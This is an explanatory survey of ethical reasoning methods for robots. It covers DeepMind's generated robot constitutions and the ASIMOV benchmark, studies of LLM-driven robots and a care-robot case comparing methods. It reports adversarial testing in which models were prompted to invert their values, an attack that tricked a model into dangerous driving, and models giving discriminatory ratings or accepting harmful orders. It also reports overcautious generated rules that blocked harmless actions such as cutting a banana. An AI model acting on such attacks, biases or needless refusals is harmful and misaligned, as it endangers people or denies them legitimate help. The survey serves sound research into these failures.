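Delphi judges sentences, whereas a robot has to judge what to do in the scene in front of it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses this with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Each time, the model receives a "constitution", which is a list of rules in ordinary English, together with a picture, a description of the robot's situation and a proposed instruction. It is then asked whether the instruction violates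 the constitution. Because the rules are part of the input, this method doesn't change the model's weights, unlike constitutional AI as a training method.

In one example, a robot chef preparing a meal is instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model returns "True", meaning a violation, with the explanation that an unattended stove is a fire hazard. Its output also includes the relevant rule and a suggestion to turn the stove off first.

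The team wanted rules for the countless small dangers of ordinary life, so it had the models write them:

1. A model looks at an ordinary photograph of a home or office and suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a chainsaw to the table.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents situations and instructions for the new picture, some of them harmful.
4. It writes rules against the harmful ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

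Another program merges thousands of these rules into a constitution, adding only rules that it doesn't already cover and that create no ethical conflict. A model then amends each rule by generating a case in which following it would be a mistake and rewriting the rule to handle that case, and the process repeats. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended version allows an injury that minimizes harm overall.

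The test set, ASIMOV, combines instructions for the altered pictures with questions based on injury reports from American hospitals and with dilemmas, some from science fiction. People labeled 1,140 instructions as desirable or undesirable, and a constitution's score is the percentage of these that the model labels the same way. The team tried 339 constitutions. They also tested an "adversary" mode, in which they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

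| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person" (two lines), amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
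| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a best score of 84.3%, against 58.6% with no constitution. Most of the difference comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the longest constitution adds about four percentage points, and two lines about being a good person add five. Evidently the model could already give most of the right answers without a constitution. Part of the lead may also be luck, because the team used the same test to choose the best of 339 constitutions and to report its score.

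Adversary mode shows that detailed rules give some protection if the model's values are bad. A short rule about goodness relies on the model's own idea of what is good, but a model can follow a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" with hardly any such idea. However, the model in this test has instructions to obey its constitution, and a model that an attacker had really taken over might ignore it.

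Amending doesn't always help either. It raised the average score of the 32 generated rules by about 12 points but lowered that of Asimov's laws by about 7. It also makes constitutions very long. Few people would check a document of 298,000 characters, which is about the length of a short novel, yet Sermanet and colleagues insist that people should review every constitution before use.

The rules can also block harmless actions. During a user's live demonstration over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items. Another generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision. The team leaves conflicts between rules largely to future work. One generated constitution puts human safety above all other goals but also requires the robot to respect people's explicit choices. These rules conflict when a patient refuses her medicine,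 and the constitution doesn't specify how the model should resolve this.

Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. It occupies the same position as Arkin's governor. They haven't built the whole system, but they tested the check on commands from an earlier attack in which researchers had tricked a model into driving dangerously. The best set-ups caught all of them, but there were only seven situations, so a score of 71.4% means missing two.

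### Discrimination and dangerous orders

The DeepMind team wrote both the constitutions and the test. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, approached the subject from outside and looked for failures. They began with a common way of letting a language model choose a robot's actions. The program describes the situation, lists the possible actions and picks the one that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the text:

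chosen action = argmax *p*(action | description)

One prompt describes a security robot that must rate people as low, medium or high risk. The researchers inserted different descriptions of a person and compared the probabilities of each rating. Mistral 7B, a small open model, assigned "high" a probability of at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people. When asked to choose the robot's facial expression, it chose disgust for Christians, Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers less often but with high confidence. It predicted that a "gypsy" person's room would be dirty but made no such prediction for a Romani person, although both words refer to the same people.

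The prompts require the model to choose based on information that should be irrelevant, and they don't offer "can't tell" as an option. A careful designer wouldn't ask a robot to guess how dangerous someone is from her religion, but a robot's software might give the model all the information it has about a user, and the model may then use details that nobody intended it to use.

The researchers also gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks for a robot, 31 of them harmful, and asked whether each task was acceptable and how difficult it would be.

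| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Google's Gemini | 3 |
| Microsoft's CoPilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) notes that people who depend on these aids compare losing one to a broken leg.

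Azeem and colleagues treat a system as unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers do with a critical part of an aircraft. This standard is sensible when a chatbot rates a harmful task as acceptable. They also count it as a failure when a chatbot rates a harmful task as feasible, which is less convincing. A robot can steal a wallet, and a chatbot can rate the theft as feasible without rating it as acceptable.

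The university's November 2025 statement describes robots powered by popular AI models as "currently unsafe", but the evidence in the 2024 paper comes from 2023 chatbots. It shows that a model can be good enough to plan a robot's work and still accept cruel orders, though it can't show how often current models do so.

### Newer models and physical limits

DeepMind's *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which expands its earlier tests with videos of developing dangers and questions about what a particular robot's body can safely do. The models performed differently on text than on images and video, and they had trouble keeping to a robot's physical limits. Smaller models and models with less time to compute were usually less accurate, but a robot that has to catch a falling patient may have to rely on one of them because it needs an answer immediately.

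*ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots at work, summarizes the results on physical limits. Every leading model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated the constraints in at least 30% of cases when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. These models are all about a year old. The failures affect moral decisions, even though they are not moral mistakes in themselves. A robot may rightly decide to help someone out of bed and then hurt her because it ignored its lifting limit.

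DeepMind also trained its own models to reason about safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that does this before it acts and leaves tasks such as avoiding collisions to separate low-level controls. Extra training in this reasoning gave the best results so far on a task that required the model to point at things while respecting safety constraints. According to *ARC*, the release of Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026 added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic.

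A check on instructions will miss some dangers however good the model is. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) distinguishes plainly unsafe orders, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, from those whose danger depends on how the robot carries them out. For example, a robot told to pass someone the scissors might deliver them point first. The researchers therefore used a video generator to simulate what the robot would do in altered scenes. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs also predicted the results of actions, but people had to write a rule for every result. A video generator doesn't need these rules, though it can get the physics wrong.

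The most recent results, from October 2026, come from *Inspect Robots* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating language models that control robot arms. Its developers gave six current models four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. The developers do not report the same for the other two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol.

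Because these models were connected to actual controls, their behavior is better evidence about robots than a chatbot's ratings are. But refusing in most trials would not satisfy Azeem and colleagues, and four instructions is a very small sample. The doll is also an odd test of ethics, since cutting up a doll harms nobody. A refusal might show that the model recognized a threatening request, or only that the words resembled ones its developers had trained it to refuse, and the refusal rate can't distinguish between the two.

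### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Asking the model for its reasons may not tell these apart, because the explanation it gives may not be what produced the verdict. Language models are still much better at giving reasons than any earlier ethical reasoner. Guarini's network could give none, and MedEthEx could only point to a clause, whereas a vision-language model can produce a fluent sentence that explains why the stove is dangerous and cites the rule.

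One reason to doubt the explanation is that it comes after the verdict. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, and each word depends only on the words before it. In the stove example, "True" comes first, so the sentence about the fire hazard can't have influenced the verdict. The same calculation inside the model may have produced both, or the model may have reached the verdict in some other way and then produced a reason that fits it.

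The cited rule, too, may not have caused the verdict. With no constitution, the model agreed with people on 83.6% of the instructions in normal mode, and the best constitutions added only a few percentage points. It would therefore probably have reached the same verdict on most instructions without the rule it cites. The citation is more informative when the verdict is strange. When the model objected to cutting a banana and cited a rule about fragile items, the rule probably was the cause, because hardly anyone would object to that without such a rule.

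Engineers could test whether a cited rule affects the model's verdict by removing the rule and asking again. In the demonstration over a video call, the model also judged an instruction to use a knife on whatever lay on the board, which was a person's hand. It returned a violation score of 92%, a measure of its confidence, and cited a rule against harming living things. If the score fell to 20% without that rule, the rule would have mattered a great deal. If it stayed at 90%, the model would have objected anyway, and the citation would explain little about the verdict. Pereira and Saptawijaya used the same kind of counterfactual to determine whether a harm is a means. Sermanet and colleagues score only verdicts, so their test gives a model full credit for a right verdict even when its reason is bad.

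Testing by comparison matters most for detecting discrimination. If GPT-3.5 were prompted to explain its prediction of a dirty room, it could easily produce a sentence about busy people and untidy desks, which would not reveal that the prediction depended on the word "gypsy". Azeem and colleagues discovered this dependence by changing only the description of the person.

Designers can also have the model write its reasoning before the verdict. On the seven driving situations, asking for this reasoning raised the score of the model with no constitution from five to six. The written reasoning can therefore affect the verdict, but it may still leave out other things that did. In the hybrid version of Delphi, a separate program calculates the verdict from judgments that a user can read, so its explanation of this last step is accurate by construction. But most of those judgments come from Delphi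 itself, and the reasons for them are hidden in its 11 billion weights.

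## The methods compared on one case

In this invented case, a care robot finds an older woman on her bathroom floor late in the evening. She is lucid, says she is unhurt and asks it not to call anyone. From its sensor readings, the robot estimates a 30% chance of a fracture. It can call a nurse or do as she asks. Its duty to protect her conflicts with its duty to respect her wishes, and neither she nor the robot knows how badly she is hurt.

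### What each method would do

A case-based program needs a store of earlier falls, the nurses' decisions about each, and weights for comparing cases. Suppose one nurse accepted a refusal from a woman with no sign of injury, and another called an ambulance for a woman whose hip was clearly broken. The new case, with a 30% chance of a fracture, lies between them. The program retrieves the first decision if it records that chance as "no fracture", and the second if it records it as "possible fracture". It could show both decisions to a human adviser, but none is present in the bathroom.

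For constraint satisfaction, the designers supply the constraints and rank or weight them. If the penalty is 4 for overriding a refusal and 10 for leaving a fracture untreated, calling has a penalty of 4 and not calling has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot doesn't call. It would call if the chance of a fracture were above 40%. If the designers rank "leave no possible fracture untreated" first, the robot calls however small the chance is. If both constraints are hard, it has no acceptable action.

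A deductive program needs an ethical code written in logical formulas. The code might forbid calling when a competent adult refuses and require it when someone is injured. The prover can't establish that the woman is injured, so it derives only the duty not to call. If the designers change "is injured" to "may be injured", it also derives a duty to call, and the two duties contradict each other in standard deontic logic. Bringsjord's robot would refer an undecided question to people, but contacting them might be what she asked it not to do. Category theory could help translate the robot's proofs into a logic that handles probability, but people would have to choose that logic.

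With abductive logic, people list the possible actions and write rules for their consequences. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats anything it can't prove as false. It can't prove that there is a fracture, so it treats waiting as harmless, and the robot waits. A probabilistic version could use the 30%, but someone would have to decide how much risk justifies a call. The doctrine of double effect wouldn't settle the matter. Help would come whether or not she objected, so overriding her is only a side effect of calling, and the program would still have to weigh it against the benefit.

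The principle that MedEthEx learned gives a definite answer once someone has scored the duties. If her refusal is fully autonomous, the robot accepts it, whatever the risk. If it isn't, and the possible fracture counts as even a small harm, the robot calls. So before it can apply the principle, the robot has to find out whether she understands her situation, whether she is in too much pain to think clearly, and whether she has an irrational fear of hospitals.

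A small neural network needs several hundred labeled falls to train on, described in a fixed code. It could take 0.3 as an input and would return a number, perhaps slightly in favor of leaving her alone. It would return a number even if none of the training cases resembled hers, and neither she nor the nurse could get a reason from it.

A fuzzy-logic robot could be given two uncontroversial rules in Narayanan's style: don't call if the risk is low and the refusal is firm, and call if the risk is high and the refusal is weak. If "low risk" falls from 1 at a 20% chance of a fracture to 0 at 60%, the risk here counts as low to degree 0.75. Her refusal is firm, so only the first rule fires and the robot doesn't call. If the chance were 70%, neither rule would fire, even though the robot would need guidance more.

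A language model comes already trained, though designers may add written rules. It would probably reply sensibly, for example by explaining the risk to her and asking whether it may call someone. It could suggest this even if nobody had listed it as an option. But a small change in the prompt might change the advice. If its written rules conflict over refusals, as those in one of DeepMind's constitutions do, nobody can be sure which rule it will follow.

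The other programs choose between calling and not calling because those are the options people gave them. A good nurse would probably begin by telling the woman that something may be broken. Telling her also matters for MedEthEx's principle, because her refusal is hardly informed if only the robot knows about the 30%. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe a similar policy for a home robot whose owner smokes. The robot confirms that he knows the dangers and, if he does, lets him smoke. A fall is harder because the woman's condition could get worse within the hour, so the robot would have to keep checking on her. If she still refuses once she knows the risk, the robot faces the original conflict again, but with a better reason to accept her answer.

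| Method | People supply | Conflicting duties | Graded or missing information | Reasons given | Guarantee | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | Coded cases and similarity weights | Closest precedent, if it decides at all | Depends on the coding | Precedents | None | Paper cases: found precedents that experts had cited |
| Constraint satisfaction | Constraints with ranks or weights | Ranks or weights decide; hard constraints may leave no option | Costs can include probabilities; overlooked facts have no effect | The violated constraint | Respects the listed constraints if the facts are right | Physical robot arm (safety); simulated drone (laws of war) |
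| Deductive logic | An ethical code and facts, as formulas | Contradiction, unless duties are ranked or conditional | Weak in standard versions | A proof | Follows the code if the facts are right | Paper cases; formal verification of a decision program |
| Abductive logic | Actions, consequences, constraints and preferences | Constraints first, then preferences | Unproved facts usually count as false; some versions use probabilities | A chain of consequences | Breaks no stored constraint if the rules are right | Paper cases: six trolley problems |
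| Inductive logic | Judged cases, scored on duties | Learned principle decides, with occasional ties | Graded scores, but no "unknown" | A clause and the cases behind it | Agrees with its training cases | Physical robot (demonstration); paper cases judged by ethicists |
| Small neural network | Labeled cases in a fixed code | Learned weights decide | Can accept degrees; "unknown" needs its own code | None | None | Paper cases: new combinations of familiar phrases |
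| Fuzzy logic | Rules and membership functions | Blends the rules that fire | Handles degrees; gaps in the rules give a default number | The rules that fired | None shown | Simulation, scored against its own labels |
| Large language model | Text, human ratings, perhaps written rules | Hard to predict | Accepts vague descriptions, but may guess | Fluent, possibly not the real ones | None | Robot-arm trials: four of six models usually refused to mutilate a doll |

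None of the tests on robot arms involved conflicting duties, so they are less impressive than they look in the table. Most of the guarantees also depend on correct facts, but the woman's case is difficult mainly because the robot doesn't know whether she is hurt.

### Narayanan's three tests

Narayanan judges ethical machines by three properties, which he takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Interactivity is how well a machine responds ethically to its surroundings. Autonomy is its ability to do its own ethical reasoning. Adaptability is how far it can change the way it reasons. He claims no earlier work achieves all three. In his view, earlier systems usually worked from fixed data instead of live sensors, adapted only by classifying new cases after training, and had so many strict rules that their autonomy is doubtful.

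Narayanan is right about interactivity for most systems but not all. About a third of the machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey took input from real or simulated sensors. The Andersons' eldercare robot rescored its options whenever its perceptions changed. Narayanan's own controller received three signals from a simulation, so it was no more interactive than Arkin's simulated drone.

For adaptability, he wants a machine's decisions to stay consistent in situations it hasn't met before. MedEthEx did this within its one dilemma, and GenEth revises its principle when an ethicist enters a case that doesn't fit. Arkin proposed a crude way for a robot to adapt after a mistake, which Gordon Briggs describes in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012). When the robot learns that it has acted unethically, it adds to a counter that represents guilt, and it acts more cautiously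 as the count rises. Narayanan's controller has no comparable mechanism.

On autonomy, he argues that a machine can't make moral decisions if it only follows rules people gave it. He writes that a car hardwired to spare a cyclist is obeying a command that allows no exceptions. But his own controller applies six principles he wrote, using curves he drew. He concedes that people must supply the first principles, and compares this to teaching children. He argues that designers don't have to foresee every situation if they supply only principles instead of hardwired commands.

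Bringsjord's designers don't have to write out every permission either, because a prover can derive one that appears nowhere in the code. MedEthEx's principle likewise gave answers in 14 cases that nobody had entered. Narayanan's controller always returns the same output for the same three readings, and he cites researchers who hold that fuzzy inference can be formalized. Both points weaken a reply he could make, that fuzzy reasoning is approximate and the other methods' reasoning is formal. A machine has no more control over its principles when a rule contains the word "risky" than when it contains a number, so the charge applies to his method as much as to the others.

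The charge may also rest on the wrong standard. If autonomy requires principles that came from nobody else, none of these machines is autonomous, and perhaps no person is. Most of the machines are autonomous to some degree if they only have to work out what to do in situations that nobody listed. A machine could also be autonomous in a stronger sense, by revising its own principles, which Narayanan's controller can't do.

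That stronger kind of autonomy may not be desirable in a care robot. Suppose the robot respects several refusals after falls and one of the women turns out to have a broken hip. If it could revise its principles, it might stop respecting refusals. A nurse might change her practice after such a case too, but her colleagues could argue with her and her patients could ask her about it. The robot's patients might find out about the change only when it overrode them. Any proof that the robot follows its policy would also no longer apply once the policy changed. A safer design would have the robot propose revisions and let people accept or reject them.

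The usual reasons for letting machines make ethical decisions don't require the machines to revise their own principles either. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues expect a shortage of caregivers to bring more robots into hospitals and nursing homes, where the robots will face moral trade-offs. They argue that there is reason to build robots that can reason morally if those robots do less harm and better protect patients' autonomy. A robot could provide these benefits with principles it can't change, as long as the principles are good and it applies them well to new situations.

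### What the surveys found

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched the literature without a date limit and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, a term they use for software as well as robots. More than half of the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples or a statement that the results looked reasonable. About half of the remaining papers used tests, and the other half used formal proofs.

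About a quarter of the machines used a real or simulated robot. Nearly 35% explained their output, and 27% could process their input automatically, so most needed a person to prepare it. Fewer than 17% let users give feedback. The surveyors asked the machines' builders to check the classifications and changed a few as a result, so the figures are probably fair. They cover only systems built before current language models.

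The field also had no benchmarks, meaning shared tasks with agreed answers. A builder has to choose a standard, and could look to ordinary people, ethicists or the law. But ordinary people disagree with each other, as do ethicists, and the law leaves most everyday conduct open. For example, it may protect the woman's right to refuse treatment after her fall, but it probably doesn't specify whether the robot should come back in ten minutes and ask again.

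In a review published in March 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that there was still no standard measure and that many researchers devised their own criteria. Nearly half of the top-down systems they examined had no evaluation. Bottom-up systems usually had one, probably because researchers who train a program on examples can easily keep some back for testing. But such a test usually measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels.

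Zhong and colleagues list several recent attempts to provide common tests. One is a simulated electricity network in which programs must share energy fairly. Another is ETHICS, a collection of written scenarios that covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. Researchers increasingly use such collections to evaluate language models. ETHICS excludes ambiguous scenarios by design, so the fallen woman's case would not have qualified. A high score would still usefully show that a model recognizes clear wrongs.

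### Why dilemmas are weak evidence

Narayanan believes that any approach must show it can cope with dilemmas, because they test whether a system can go beyond what it has learned. A dilemma that was new to both the machine and its designers would test this. But the builders of the trolley programs and of Bringsjord's hospital example knew beforehand which answers they wanted.

A set dilemma also gives the program the relevant facts and a short list of options, which it would otherwise have to work out itself. Dennis and Fisher noticed this in the systems they reviewed, whose case studies used very simple ways of gathering evidence or had an outside source supply the facts in the right form. If the fallen woman's case reached a program as "competent adult refuses help; injury possible", someone would already have done the hardest part, which is reducing the situation to those facts.

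Stenseke's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *How to build nice robots* (2025), raises a different problem. Philosophers construct cases like the trolley problem to find where two theories diverge. These cases leave out the risk and uncertainty in most real decisions, as well as the far more numerous situations where the theories agree. People hardly notice those situations as moral ones because they behave decently in them automatically. A machine does so only if someone builds in or trains that behavior. A robot might give the approved answer to all six trolley problems and still drive past a woman on the floor because its battery was low.

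Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude from the same fact that builders could restrict a machine to an ordinary setting and test it there without first settling the hard cases. Serious dilemmas are rare in ordinary life, and experts and laypeople largely agree on how to behave in everyday situations.

For the care robot, such a test might use 200 staged falls with actors, and nurses who had no part in the design would judge the robot's decisions. The robot would have to find out for itself whether the person was confused or in pain. Some pairs of falls would differ only in something irrelevant, such as the person's accent, to check that the decision stayed the same. The testers would also need a baseline. If the nurses thought a call was right in 160 of the 200 falls, a robot that always called would score 80%, so a score of 85% would be little evidence of ethical reasoning.

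### Recognizing the relevant facts

The robot in Briggs's paper must follow only one rule, which is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. Briggs chose the rule because a program can apply it trivially once it has the facts, so any wrong action must come from failing to get the facts right. He then imagines an operator determined to make the robot break the rule.

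The robot refuses when its operator orders it to knock down the red tower of cans. He then turns it to face the tower and orders it to go straight. It drives into the cans because nobody gave it the rule that driving forward would knock them down. Its designers could add that rule, but they would need others for a tower hidden behind another one, or a tower that falls sideways into its neighbor. If the robot could also throw things, it would need many more. Checking every possible consequence could take so long that the robot never acts. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. A machine has to work out which consequences matter without going through all the ones that don't.

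The next version can predict collisions and understand speech, but it believes whatever it hears. The operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green, so the robot knocks it down. When the designers make it trust its own sensors, he claims that the owner has given him the red tower. They then program it to stop believing anyone who has given an unethical order. This defeats him, but it also makes the robot useless to honest people who forget which tower is which, because it no longer believes them when they explain their mistake.

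Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out what people believe and intend. Before it treats an operator as malicious, it needs to establish that he knows the rule, realizes what his order will do and wants it done anyway. A short conversation might be enough, because an honest operator will apologize and withdraw the order if the robot points out that going straight would destroy the red tower.

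The care robot has the same problem with the woman's claim that she is unhurt. She may be right, or she may be in shock, embarrassed or afraid of losing her home. The robot will leave some injured people on the floor if it believes everyone who claims to be fine, but treating every refusal as a symptom would make it impossible for anyone to refuse help. None of the methods in the table solves this, because each needs some judgment about her state of mind to reach a good decision.

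Today's language models can hold the conversation that Briggs wanted, which would have been very hard to program into his robot. But the operator can also trick them, as researchers showed by talking a model into driving dangerously. Talking also helps only with facts that people know, so the woman can explain why she doesn't want a nurse but not what condition her hip is in.

### The cost of computing

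Even with perfect information, a robot may not have time to work out what it should do. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the number grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does, even a fast computer soon takes too long as the problem gets larger. Stenseke analyzed the computations that different ethical theories require and concluded that nearly all the decision problems involved are intractable unless they are restricted in some way.

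Planning shows why. Suppose the care robot can do one of five things each minute. It then has 25 possible plans for the next two minutes, about 9.8 million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. Considering how the woman might respond to each action would make these numbers far larger.

Stenseke argues that rules are harder for a robot to apply than they look. He imagines a robot called KantBot that acts instantly on its duties, but only because it has already stored an enormous amount of knowledge about which act is right in which situation. When its builders upgrade it to work out for itself whether a rule could hold for everyone, it becomes as slow as a robot that calculates consequences. In this case, a robot can check the rule "never override a competent refusal" without forecasting anything, but deciding whether the refusal is competent may take more work than the rest of the decision.

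A robot that learns does much of its computation during training, so it can respond quickly afterwards. But designers must choose what it learns from, and they lose the kind of guarantee that a proof would give. Stenseke notes that researchers still can't fully explain why large networks handle new cases as well as they do.

A care robot could still be useful despite these results, which concern problems in their general form. If the robot considers six actions and looks two steps ahead, it has only 36 plans to compare. People also face similar limits and still make reasonable decisions. Stenseke holds that a theory is too demanding if the agent following it can't solve the problems it involves.

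The restrictions have ethical effects, though. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots with a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each action before the robot chooses one. According to Dennis and Fisher, the first version divided the space around the robot into a grid and evaluated every possible move. A later version evaluated only a few options generated by the robot's control system. This was more practical, but the control system now made part of the ethical decision by limiting which options the engine could evaluate. Similarly, the care robot couldn't choose to explain the risk and ask again if nobody had included that among its six actions, even with a faster computer.

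### Systems that combine methods

About a quarter of the papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey used more than one kind of technology. In these combined systems, each part usually provides something the others lack, as the constraints and the optimizer do in Arkin's governor.

Arkin and a colleague later adapted the governor for conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so the caregiver may miss signs of distress or embarrassment. Dennis and Fisher describe a system in which one part gathers evidence, such as raised voices, and turns it into logical statements. The other part applies rules to those statements to choose a remark or gesture to ease the situation. This system has more time to respond than a robot that must prevent an accident, and a mistaken remark does much less harm than a mistaken attack.

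The Bristol robots use a simulator to predict where people and robots will go. A weighted sum then scores each action by how close it brings people and the robot to danger, and how close it brings the robot to its goal. Zhong and colleagues report that the group tested this on small wheeled robots near a virtual hole. The robot first had only to avoid the hole, then to intercept another robot that stood in for a human, and finally to try to protect two such stand-ins at once. In later experiments with two Nao robots, one played the human. The other had to choose between obedience and human safety in some trials, and it followed Asimov's laws throughout.

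These experiments tested conflicting aims on physical robots, which few projects have done. But robots also stood in for the people, and the danger was simple to define. Simulation is much better suited to predicting a fall into a hole than to predicting whether a patient will feel that her independence has been taken away.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also added formal verification to the first Bristol system. They replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how serious each outcome was and who would suffer it. A model checker could then prove, for example, that the robot chooses an action it expects to end with the human falling into the hole only if it expects every other action to end the same way. The simulator supplies these predictions, and the proof covers the choice the robot makes from them.

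Two other combinations apply directly to the woman on the floor. One, described by Zhong and colleagues, is a design by Tamas Madl and Stan Franklin based on LIDA, a model of human cognition. It recalls stored rules when they fit the situation, which makes its ordinary behavior predictable, and relies on simulated feelings when they don't. Detecting that someone has fallen activates "concern", which leads the system to call for help. But the design could mishandle the woman's request. If a stored rule about respecting refusals fits her case, concern may never be activated. If no such rule fits, concern may lead the robot to override her request without considering what she said.

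Ramanayake and Nallur's eldercare robot reverses the order by starting with rules. It may temporarily break a rule for someone's benefit if expert knowledge, stored as cases, supports an exception. Its rule would be to do as the woman asks, but it could call anyway if experts had approved a call in very similar falls. This is a good use of precedents because designers don't have to write every exception into the rule. They still have to decide how similar a case must be to override what a competent person has said.

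A machine that combines methods may also get conflicting verdicts from them. Tolmeijer and colleagues ask what it should do then, and when it should switch from one method to another. Dennis and Fisher propose a design in which separate programs each gather evidence about one ethical feature, using whatever technique suits it, and the machine then decides by a single set of readable rules. For the fallen woman, the robot might use a neural network to estimate the chance of a fracture and a language model to find out, by talking with her, how well she understands the risk. If the robot then made a bad decision, engineers could check whether an estimate or a rule was at fault. People would still have to write the rule for what the robot should do if she understands the 30% risk and refuses anyway.
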